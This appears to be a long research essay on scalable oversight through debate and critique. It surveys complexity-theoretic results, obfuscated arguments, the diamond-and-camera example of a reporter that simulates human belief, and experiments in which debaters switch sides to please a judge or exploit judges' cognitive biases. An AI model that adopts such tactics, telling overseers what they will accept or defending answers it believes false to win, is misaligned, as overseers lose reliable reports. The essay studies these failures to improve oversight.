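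Much of this pattern could arise even if the reasoning itself does no harm, because models write more when a question is difficult. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing long and short solutions by the same model to the same question, using the same plan. Before this control, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 for one small Qwen model. With the plan held fixed, the link almost vanished. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer solutions to competition mathematics problems were only half a percentage point less accurate. When extra text did help, it tended to contain checks of earlier work, while elaboration alone made no difference.

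This is a good reason to be careful with findings such as those of *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which reports that long deliberation was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe or intend. Harder questions could lead to both longer deliberation and more failures, but limiting reasoning improved the results, which is stronger evidence of harm. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a way to justify one, and they did better when they had to reason first and match their conclusion to the options afterwards. Wang and Reid's evidence on length comes from mathematics, where a model can often check a step, and it may not apply to questions about beliefs and intentions.

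### Where the cost falls

Both the rules and the written reasoning lose most of their accuracy on a minority of cases or kinds of task. The kidney rules were too coarse for kidneys of middling quality, while the models in the pattern experiments stated wrong rules and then partly relied on them. Longer rules might fix the kidney problem, but describing a wrong rule at greater length would not correct it.

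Many answers are probably settled before the written steps can affect them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, at each step of a response, how likely the model was to reach the right answer from there. Turning on a model's thinking mode raised the share of responses already likely to succeed at the first step from 24% to 61%, but few additional responses recovered from a bad start. Averages that include many answers settled early can hide a large loss of accuracy on the rest.

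It therefore matters whether overseers can tell which cases lose accuracy without yet knowing the right answers. In the kidney study they could, because two sets of rules failed to agree confidently on about a fifth of the kidneys, and those kidneys accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Overseers could have a language model answer each question twice, once with written reasoning and once without, and look closely at the questions where the answers differ. This would miss any question on which both answers are wrong in the same way.

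When a model gives different answers with and without reasoning, overseers need its record on similar questions with known answers to tell which one to trust. The answer with reasoning is usually more reliable in arithmetic, but the answer without it may be more reliable when the task is to learn a hidden grammar. The models in these experiments could also reason in whatever way worked best for them, and training them to write for a weaker reader can reduce accuracy further.

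## Debate in theory: which knowledge can be argued step by step

The theoretical case for debate is based on a result from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the question. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of that size, such as its square. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one is much harder, as with a very large sudoku. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long that takes. A typical PSPACE problem is working out who would win a long board game under perfect play. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE contains far harder problems than NP does.

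Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, which on its own can settle only problems in P. If a single model offers it solutions to check, it can settle problems in NP. If an opponent may reply, it can settle problems where one side has a statement that no reply defeats. Each further turn extends the range of problems it can settle. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE.

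One example is counting the primes among numbers with up to 100 binary digits. There are about 10³⁰ such numbers, too many for a judge to test. A debater states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After 100 splits, only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done only 100 additions and one test. Since a false total would lose to a good opponent, the debater's best strategy is to state the true one.

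Barnes and colleagues use a smaller version to show how vague language can make this fail. A debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When challenged, it claims that there are five up to 10, and then that there are two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left and the claim is false. A dishonest debater would like to choose the meaning after seeing which point the opponent attacks. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from before the attack. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are too long for anyone to read in full.

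These proofs assume that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy, and some of their doubts about it concern knowledge that is hard to articulate. A judge can sometimes rule on a step without understanding its terms. In their example, which uses the category theory terms "free functors" and "left adjoints", anyone can see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. But people often reason with complex concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to mechanical steps.

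Many judgements also combine several pieces of evidence, while a debate follows a single line of argument. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the opponent attack one piece of it. This works if the pieces add up, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works in general. The many small cues in a photograph of a retina may not add up in this way.

### Two ways of knowing

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), take these doubts further, after experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew little physics. They hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something, either by reasoning step by step about what follows from what, as in logic or calculation, or by learning patterns from data and generalising from them. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. Barnes thought it handles rules of thumb badly, and these are learned from data.

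Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, a debate could check whether it did, in the same way as it could check a count of primes. As Barnes explained to Filan, the debater would say how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and the opponent would challenge one half, which would then be split again. For the retinal network's 284,335 patients, 19 halvings would narrow the dispute to a single patient. But the debaters would need to know the rule's exact score on any part of the data that an opponent might pick, and an efficient model does not store those scores.

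The trainers could test the rule themselves, without a debate, if they still had the data and somebody first stated the rule. For the retinal network, the only complete statement of the rule is the network itself.

The division into two kinds of knowledge is a working assumption, and a single judgement can draw on both. Training might move the boundary between them. Barnes suggests that people may lose track of their reasoning because keeping it has not been very useful to them, and that models rewarded for explaining themselves might do better. Such training could preserve reasoning that a model would otherwise discard, but it would not help with patterns the model learned directly from data, because there was never any reasoning to preserve.

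### Why an expert can rightly be 90% sure

Barnes and Christiano think experts can rightly be 90% confident in far more cases than they can prove to a layperson. To prove an answer, the expert would have to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step and that supported the answer with 90% confidence. The expert's concepts shorten the reasoning, so an argument without them is much longer. The expert may also trust those concepts because of experience rather than any argument.

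The longer an argument is, the less sure a judge can be that every step is right. Barnes and Christiano show one honest argument that already has about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims all being true, a layperson who is 99% sure of each claim can be only 74% sure of the conclusion. To be 90% sure of it, they would need to be about 99.65% sure of each claim. Barnes and Christiano think that even 99% is probably too much to ask of a judge.

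This multiplication doesn't apply to the expert. A physicist who has correctly answered about nine in ten similar problems can be 90% sure of the next answer, however many steps a full argument would take.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters with unlimited computing power could find the weak claim in an argument of any length, but real models cannot. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do calculations in P, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it using random numbers and occasionally makes a mistake. MA is close to NP, and researchers generally believe it is much smaller than PSPACE.

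The judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would expose a problem if there were one. The argument must therefore be either short enough to check thoroughly or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. Debate could still help people with arguments that are too long for them to check unaided, but perhaps not with arguments that are long compared with the computation available in training.

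The limit matters because of what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can locate the flaw. Under earlier rules, a debater could give up a small part of its score to choose which claim the next round would examine, and an honest debater would recover those points on reaching the error. This method fails if the honest debater doesn't know where to look.

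Their example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, runs a quick test that can show a number is not prime without revealing its factors, and proves that the test is reliable.

The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. It picks a number X and splits this into two claims, that there are none below X and that there are none from X upwards. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. If it could reliably identify a false half at every split, it could find the factors. Suppose the dishonest debater keeps splitting until each claim concerns a single number. Only two of the claims are then false. The judge can check any one of them by division, but a random check would almost never land on a false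 one.

The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and claim that the proof about the test contains an error that is too hard to find. The judge now has two arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it contains an error but cannot say where.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a real debate. The proof about the test is fairly short, so a judge could see that an error in it would be much easier to find than the factors of a 617-digit number. The opponent's failure to find an error is then evidence that the proof is sound.

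But they also give a general recipe for such arguments, and the arguments need not look suspicious. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and that neither debater can settle, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, "A implies F" is false in logic if and only if A is true, so exactly one of the two claims is false. The debater supports each claim with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

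Barnes and Christiano believe they can build arguments of this kind for all the physics problems they were studying, such as what happens to the water level when icebergs melt, but the evidence is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had mainly written a number of these arguments and looked them over. They had not firmly established that the strategy works, or systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

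### Knowing that someone would have found the flaw

An honest debater with a long argument can still win by persuading the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. The opponent's failure to find a flaw is strong evidence only if opponents usually find the flaws in arguments of this kind. Suppose the judge initially sees a 50% chance of a flaw, and the opponent finds none. If opponents find 90% of such flaws, that probability falls to 9%. If they find only 5%, it falls just to 49%.

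The honest debater may know that such flaws are easy to find, but only from what Barnes and Christiano call "an intuition based on seeing many examples". In a comment below the article, Barnes imagines a physicist who has worked through many problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another is cleaner. This feeling may be very reliable, but the judge has only the physicist's word for it, and the opponent can claim the same feeling about the other argument. One reader suggested a further debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes replied that the reasons for suspicion might be just as hard to justify in that debate.

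The physicist's tacit knowledge here is about the argument, not icebergs. So even an answer with a sound step-by-step argument can depend on knowledge the honest debater cannot put into words.

This does not always create an articulation penalty. In a perfect stalemate, the judge is equally likely to accept either answer, so a reward for acceptance alone gives the model no reason to prefer either one. A penalty arises only if something else makes the judge more likely to accept the false answer. For example, a judge who distrusts long arguments would favor the false answer whenever it has a short argument and the true answer needs a long one.

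### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines a model that may have no step-by-step argument. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the actions whose forecasts look good. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera and take the diamond, the predictor must account for this to forecast the picture correctly, but the picture will still show a diamond.

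The developers could train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Two different reporters would do equally well on cases where people know the answer: a direct translator, which bases its answers on the predictor's understanding of events, and a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. If the thief fools the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Whenever the people supplying the training answers make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake. It gives answers that people would accept, as does a model that has switched to the most defensible answer.

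Debate could help people detect subtler tampering and so supply correct training answers in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Scientific research, even with AI helpers who debate, proceeds through ideas and arguments that people can follow. The predictor may therefore learn a model of the world that nobody can justify except by showing that it predicts well.

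To show that the diamond was gone, a debater would have to establish that the predictor's model describes the world correctly and that the diamond's absence follows from it. The debater might be able to argue the second point step by step. But the reason to trust the model is its success on data, which debate has trouble checking.

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough for them to reject a method. They have not shown that real predictors work as this counterexample describes, although they think language models may already do some of their thinking in ways that are alien to people.

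One reply is to require the predictor to use concepts that people understand, or to have it predict what people would conclude after more research and debate. But it might then predict less accurately, and other developers could gain an advantage by training without the restriction. Irving and colleagues had already considered a similar trade-off and suggested that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, because such answers may be less trustworthy. They argued that waiting for systems that can explain themselves would preserve most of the value, as long as the delay was acceptable.

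Overseers can also ask a model only for the fact, without an argument for it. The diamond's owner needs to know that it is gone, but not how the predictor worked that out. Christiano and colleagues took this approach and looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator. They considered several ideas, including penalties for reporters that were too complex or too slow, but could describe a way each might fail. Barnes hoped to cover what debate could not with imitative generalisation, in which people judge with the help of background knowledge that a model has extracted from data.

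### What later theory adds

*Debate update* left two problems unsolved: honest debaters with limited computing power, and knowledge that comes from data. Later theory has made more progress on the first. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies protocols in which an honest debater can win with limited computation. It proves that in such a protocol, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even if its strategies must run within a fixed time limit.

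Holland and colleagues describe one of these protocols, in which debaters argue about the result of a fixed procedure that can use human judgements. At each step, one debater states the probability of the next result. The other can accept this probability or stop the debate, and the judge then checks it by sampling that step many times. If the debate continues, both debaters contribute to a random number that determines the step's result, so neither can control it. This helps with a problem that Irving and colleagues left open. In their scheme, a debater describing a random process could choose a plausible result at every step and still reach an extremely unlikely outcome.

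The procedure must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the human judgements have only a limited effect on the final answer. The less stable it is, the more samples the judge needs. Even if an error of one percentage point in the judgements shifts the answer by at most one point, the formula requires 20 to 30 million samples of a disputed step. Proofs like this often use much larger numbers than are needed in practice, and a model trained to imitate the judge could supply some of the samples. An argument that a single hidden error can overturn is far less stable. Prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol, addresses obfuscated arguments more directly by asking a debater to assign probabilities to its opponent's claims.

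Doubly-efficient debate can use the judge's tacit knowledge, but it does not count a debater's intuition as evidence. The procedure could include a person's judgment of whether a face looks familiar, and the person would not have to explain it. It could also use the output of an outside program such as the retinal network, but only if the procedure's designers already trusted the network.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation with about a million simple logical operations. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other uses 20 bits to point to one that is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits, the disputed result and its two inputs, which is 23 bits in total. In general, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a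 calculation with s operations.

Debate can provably settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly if the judge can read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information that depends only on the size of the question. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows in advance which function they are arguing about.

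The retinal network's calculation also consists of simple operations. Even if there were 140 trillion of them, a judge could confirm that the network had rated a photograph as male by reading 50 bits. But this would not confirm that the patient is male, and nobody has an exact formula for determining that from the photograph.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, make learning the central problem. They think AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from having learned facts about the world that people have not. In their model, debaters face a series of questions. For each one, they propose and debate an answer, then hear the judge's verdict but never the true answer. They don't know in advance which arguments the judge accepts, so they have to learn this from the verdicts. The paper defines a "debate learning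 dimension", which is the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without making random choices.

Cooperation can greatly reduce mistakes. In one example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters can be wrong half the time even though each plays a strategy with the best worst-case guarantee. On some of the questions, both debaters know the answer is 0. Against a good opponent, the proposer can win with 0 only by choosing the right one of two arguments, and it has to guess which, so it wins half the time. If it answered 1 instead, a good opponent would always win.

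These debaters know more than they can reliably argue, but they have no reason to switch, so there is no articulation penalty. Their mistakes can all come from a different question. The strategy's guarantee applies only to the worst case, where the proposer already expects to lose half its debates. The proposer can therefore be careless on an easier question without weakening the guarantee.

Wrong verdicts by the judge can lead to disproportionately many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues show that if the judge gives k wrong verdicts and the debate learning dimension is d, then in some cases every strategy makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to kd. They also give a strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16kd mistakes in expectation. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each question and k of these answers are wrong, the number of mistakes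 can stay much closer to k.

Although this theory is about learning, it assumes that every true answer has a case that would convince the judge against any reply. If the best arguments on a question favour a false answer, the theory can only treat the result as a wrong verdict. If this happens on one question in fifty and d is 10, the upper limit of 16kd is more than three times the number of questions, so it guarantees nothing.

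## Debate in experiments: whether debaters keep to what they believe

In most debate experiments, researchers told one model to defend the correct answer and another to defend a wrong one, then counted how often a judge picked the correct answer. This measures how well a debate informs the judge, but the debaters can't change their answers to win.

### Debaters with assigned sides

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Language models debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. When the judge was a language model, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

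The team then made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model picked as most convincing. This made the judge more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, but making consultants more persuasive made the judge less accurate. If the result for debate held on every question, rewarding models when the judge accepts their answers would favour true answers more strongly as models improved.

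There are reasons to doubt that this finding holds for knowledge that is hard to state. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program told the judge which quotations were genuine. Without such a check, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which it was right. They also used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. These choices were sensible for testing whether a judge can recover a known answer, but they favour knowledge that a debater can put into words, since the evidence is in the text and the debater only has to find it. When human judges went wrong after a debate, the most common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations, and a more skilful debater could have made a better case from the same story.

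*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. When the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, all but the weakest judge were more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Without a hidden text, debate helped a little or not at all. Quotable evidence may therefore account for much of debate's advantage, although judges also had more to gain when they lacked the text. Elasky and colleagues later found that debate without a hidden text helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

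The 2024 experiments also included an "open" debate, in which one debater argued for the answer it favoured. The researchers asked the model each question directly, then selected from debates they had already run the debater whose assigned side matched that answer. The model was never asked to choose an answer with a judge in mind, so it had no opportunity to give up its own answer in order to win.

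The model's direct answers were right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. In consultancy, the judge accepted the model's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, the judge accepted far fewer of the model's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. A model trained on those verdicts would have had an incentive to change the right answers that lost. Since the debates covered both sides of every question, researchers could use the existing records to count how often the model's right answers lost.

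### Letting the debaters choose

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), María Victoria Carro and colleagues asked debaters to choose a side. They collected 300 subjective questions, of which 250 were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The other 50 were disputed matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

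The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model every question five times, required a clear position, and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145 questions. They call this measure of belief relatively weak.

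Next, they told each model that its goal was to convince a judge and asked which of two positions it wanted to defend. In one condition they described the judge as someone likely to reject the model's usual answer. For example, if a model had put duty above retribution, they described a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. In the other condition they did not describe the judge.

The models often took the judge's side when they expected a judge who disagreed with them, but they rarely gave up their earlier view when they had no description of the judge. The difference was far too large to be chance in both debate and consultancy. Facing an opponent did not reliably discourage switching. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they would argue alone, but the two OpenAI models switched more often when they would face an opponent.

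The researchers then ran full debates in which each debater spoke three times. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model that they told to be objective. The disagreeing judge existed only in the debaters' instructions, so the verdicts cannot show whether siding with such a judge would have helped a debater win.

All four models won more often when they argued for what they had believed beforehand, though the size of the advantage varied. In debates where the debaters spoke in turn, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were about equally persuasive when defending their own views, but Claude Sonnet 4's persuasiveness fell much more than o3's when they argued against those views. The advantage also appeared in consultancy, where there was no opponent to expose an insincere argument.

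At face value, this advantage should discourage switching, but it may come from the positions themselves. On any one question, the judge chose the same position in about 85% of its verdicts, largely regardless of which model defended it. The debaters also had similar moral priorities. For example, when a dilemma required breaking either the law or a promise, they consistently obeyed the law. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shares these priorities, a debater defending its own belief will often be defending the judge's belief too, and will win more often even if sincerity adds nothing to its arguments. A fairer test would use questions on which two debaters hold opposite views and have each argue both sides. Each position would then be defended once by a debater that believes it and once by a debater that doesn't.

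A result from Carro and colleagues points in the opposite direction. They gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. An implausible position may simply need more support than a plausible one, such as the view that a personal trainer should not invent qualifications.

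Whatever the cause, the choice of reward in training matters. Rewarding models for winning these debates would have favoured their own views, while rewarding clear arguments with plenty of evidence would have favoured the views they rejected.

The condition without a description of the judge comes closest to testing for an articulation penalty. The models knew they had to win and still mostly kept their views, but they also argued those views more successfully, so they had little reason to give them up. When they did have a reason, it came from the judge's supposed opinions rather than from difficulty making their case, so the experiments did not isolate an articulation penalty.

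They also used questions without correct answers, and they prompted the models instead of training them. The models' choices show that they can switch sides when told to win, but not that training on verdicts would make this a habit, or that the habit would carry over to ordinary questions outside a debate.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Questions with correct answers make it easier to measure how far a judge's opinions can outweigh a good argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), many of the same researchers compared 507 people with eight language models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and each judge picked the statement they thought was true from a pair. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general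 topic.

Among people who judged a debate on their own, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. A model rewarded for the approval of the debate group would have done best to give the false statement before the debate and the true one afterwards. Debate therefore reversed the incentive, but the margin was modest, as the false statement still received more than two in five votes.

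Groups did better than individuals. When the researchers combined the verdicts of several people who had read a debate and gave confident judges more weight, the groups chose correctly 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Individuals were also more often right when they were confident. After reading a debate, they were correct in 61% of all verdicts and in 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Trainers could therefore discard hesitant verdicts, but they would then have no signal on the questions that people found hardest.

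Some of the model judges hardly responded to argument. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false general belief in its instructions, and it chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debates and 8% afterwards. A debater that knew this would win 92% of its debates by defending the false statement. By the earlier two-answer calculation, even a debater that was 99% sure of the truth would earn more by doing so unless correctness made up at least 46% of its reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given a false belief, improved from 4% to 20%. These judges may have resisted argument because they were following their instructions, so the figures probably exaggerate how strongly a model holds on to a belief it acquired in training.

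But judges without a planted belief also varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. With Gemma as judge, debaters went from a strong incentive to tell the truth to a slight incentive to defend the falsehood.

One remedy is to keep debaters from learning what their judge thinks. A debater that could not tell whether its judge held true or false beliefs would gain nothing by guessing at the judge's opinions, but it would also gain almost nothing by telling the truth. When the researchers pooled the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge with true beliefs and with false ones, the true statement won 50.8% of the debates.

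Style can also change a verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories in which both sides used the same facts, but one accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They added jargon, length or logical fallacies, or used an early piece of information to frame everything after it. Among 369 readers, this shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the right person. No technique had a significant effect on its own.

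Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the other, so randomly chosen rewrites would probably have had less effect. Both sides could also use the tricks. A model that learned them could use them to argue for the answer it already believed, which would make its arguments less honest without changing its answer. The tricks would encourage a model to switch answers only if they helped a weak case more than a strong one, and an average over both sides cannot show whether they do.

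### Debaters trained to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to report that training debaters made a judge more accurate. Their debaters also answered questions about stories, but the researchers assigned the sides, so training could improve the arguments but not the choice of answer. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from around the same time, Julian Michael said the main gap in the field was that researchers had shown debate could make supervisors more accurate, but not that it could be used to train more accurate models.

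The Gemini experiment by Kenton and colleagues in 2026 went further, because the model chose its own answers to mathematics problems and became more accurate as it trained on a judge's verdicts. In a variation, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training overrode the instruction and raised it to a similar peak. Correct solutions were evidently easier to win with than false ones, as one would expect in competition mathematics, where a right answer usually comes with steps that a judge can check.

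None of these experiments tested whether training moved debaters away from the answers they thought most likely. Rising accuracy does not rule this out, because a model could become much better at problems it can argue about and slightly worse at a few that it cannot, and its average accuracy would still rise.

### What a direct test would look like

A direct test needs questions whose answers the researchers know but leave out of the reward. Before any training, they would estimate the model's credence in each answer from repeated answers, stated probabilities and a probe. They would then have the model argue for each answer many times and record how often the judge accepts it. Comparing the two sets of measurements would identify the questions on which the model believes one answer but could win more easily by arguing for another.

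Such questions may be rare in ordinary datasets, so the researchers would probably have to look for them. Possible sources include strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar, facts that a model recalls without any supporting detail, and retinal photographs, provided that the model can classify them well. Each question would need to be paired with another on which the model has similar credences but favours the answer that is easier to defend.

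The researchers would then train several copies of the model. One copy would choose its answers freely and earn its reward from the judge's verdicts. A second would have the same judge and reward, but the researchers would assign its sides at random, so it would get as much practice at arguing but could not gain from its choice of answer. A third would be rewarded for correct answers, to show how accurate the model could become. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, have already used reinforcement learning to build a version of prover-estimator debate on long texts with checkable answers, so this kind of training is practical.

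After training, every copy would answer the questions again, both in debates and in ordinary conversation, along with new questions of the same kinds. The researchers would also train a new probe for each copy to measure its credences again, because training changes a model's activations and an old probe might misread them. The pattern of changes would help distinguish an articulation penalty from the two losses that resemble it.

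| Source of the loss | Believed answer is hard to defend | Believed answer is easy to defend | Credence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation penalty | Answers move to the side that wins more easily | Few answers change | May still favour the old answer |
| Readable arguments are harder to produce | More mistakes, in no particular direction | More mistakes here too | May fall along with accuracy |
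| The judge is not convinced | Answers stay the same but lose debates | Few answers change | Stays about the same |

The comparison between the first two copies matters most. If both moved towards the more defensible answers, practice at arguing would be enough to explain the change. If only the copy with a free choice moved, the reward for choosing would be the more likely cause.

The test would need a fairly large set of questions. Suppose the model has a calibrated credence of 0.7 in each of its answers to 1,000 questions whose answers are hard to defend, and training makes it switch its answer on 200 of them. About 140 right answers would become wrong and 60 wrong ones would become right, so accuracy would fall from 70% to 62%. With only 100 questions, about 14 answers would become wrong and 6 would become right, a difference that could easily be chance. If these questions made up a twentieth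 of a larger test, overall accuracy would drop by only 0.4 points. In the Gemini experiment accuracy rose by about eight points, which would have hidden such a loss.

Some of the chosen questions will have answers that look hard to defend only because they did badly by chance in the first round of debates. The researchers should therefore repeat those debates and use the new results to estimate how much a debater gains by switching on each question.

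A smaller experiment, using prompts instead of training, could come first. It would give debaters the same choice that Carro and colleagues did, but on questions with known answers and without describing the judge's opinions. The debaters would instead see which arguments the judge had accepted on similar questions. If they moved away from answers they believed but could not easily defend, the full training experiment would be well worth running. Keeping those answers would be only mildly reassuring, because thousands of rewarded debates could still teach a model to abandon them even if a few examples in a prompt did not.

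## Critique: flaws a model can detect but cannot name

Under critique, an answer passes unless the critic can point to something wrong with it, so the model doesn't have to argue for its answer as it would in a debate. In the simplest training scheme, a model writes an answer, a critic writes the most serious objection it can find, and the model earns a reward if the judge rejects the objection.

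This helps a model that is right but cannot say why. The retinal network would not have to explain the verdict "male", as long as no critic could show that it was wrong. But a wrong answer is also accepted if no critic can show what is wrong with it. Suppose a model writes two summaries of a news article. One gives a wrong date, and the other gets every fact right but leaves a false impression. A critic might recognise that the second summary is worse but be able to name only the wrong date. The judge then rejects the first summary and accepts the second. Because the reward doesn't reflect what the critic knew about the second summary, training makes misleading summaries more common.

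In the two-answer calculation, critique gives A and B the same v when neither has a flaw that anyone can name. Training then gives a model that believes A no incentive to switch to B, but it also won't correct a model that already gives B. An articulation penalty arises when B's flaw is hard to name and the critic can find some small fault in A.

The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between how well a model recognises bad answers and how well it can say what is wrong with them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, illustrate the worry about this gap by noting that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but may struggle to explain why a photograph of a cat does not show a dog.

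The team at OpenAI trained models to summarise what a passage says about a topic, judge whether a summary has a flaw, and write critiques. People who saw up to eight critiques found 45% of the flaws that writers had hidden in misleading summaries, compared with 27% for people without help.

### Picking the better of two answers

Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between detecting flaws and critiquing them by using each skill to choose between two answers the model had written to the same question. Acting as a discriminator, the model gave each answer a probability of containing a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower probability. For the other method, the model wrote a critique of each answer. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less severe flaw. The gap is the quality of the discriminator's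 picks minus the quality of the picks based on critiques. Because both answers are to the same question, the discriminator can't score well just by recognising hard questions.

The gap on this measure can be small even when the critic leaves many flaws unnamed, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gets half of its additions right and writes two independent answers to each sum. Both answers are right in 25% of pairs, both are wrong in 25%, and the other 50% are mixed. If the discriminator picks the right answer from 90% of the mixed pairs, its overall accuracy is 25% + 45% = 70%. Now suppose the critic names a real error in 70% of wrong answers, the person rejects every false critique, and the researchers pick at random when no critique survives. They pick the right answer from 85% of the mixed pairs, so their overall accuracy is 25% + 42.5% = 67.5%. The gap is only 2.5 points, although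 the critic named no real error in 30% of wrong answers.

For the artificial tasks, a program checked the answers and critiques in place of a person.

| Task | What a critique had to name | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Anything wrong or missing | Positive, and about the same for larger and smaller models |
| 3-SAT, a logic puzzle | A condition that the proposed solution breaks | Positive |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
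| RACE, a reading test | A wrong answer and the correct option | Negative |

The critic can guess, because the checker throws out bad guesses, but nobody checks the discriminator's scores. A negative gap therefore does not mean that a model can name more flaws than it can detect. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative gaps would disappear if a model also had to judge the critiques, but they did not test this.

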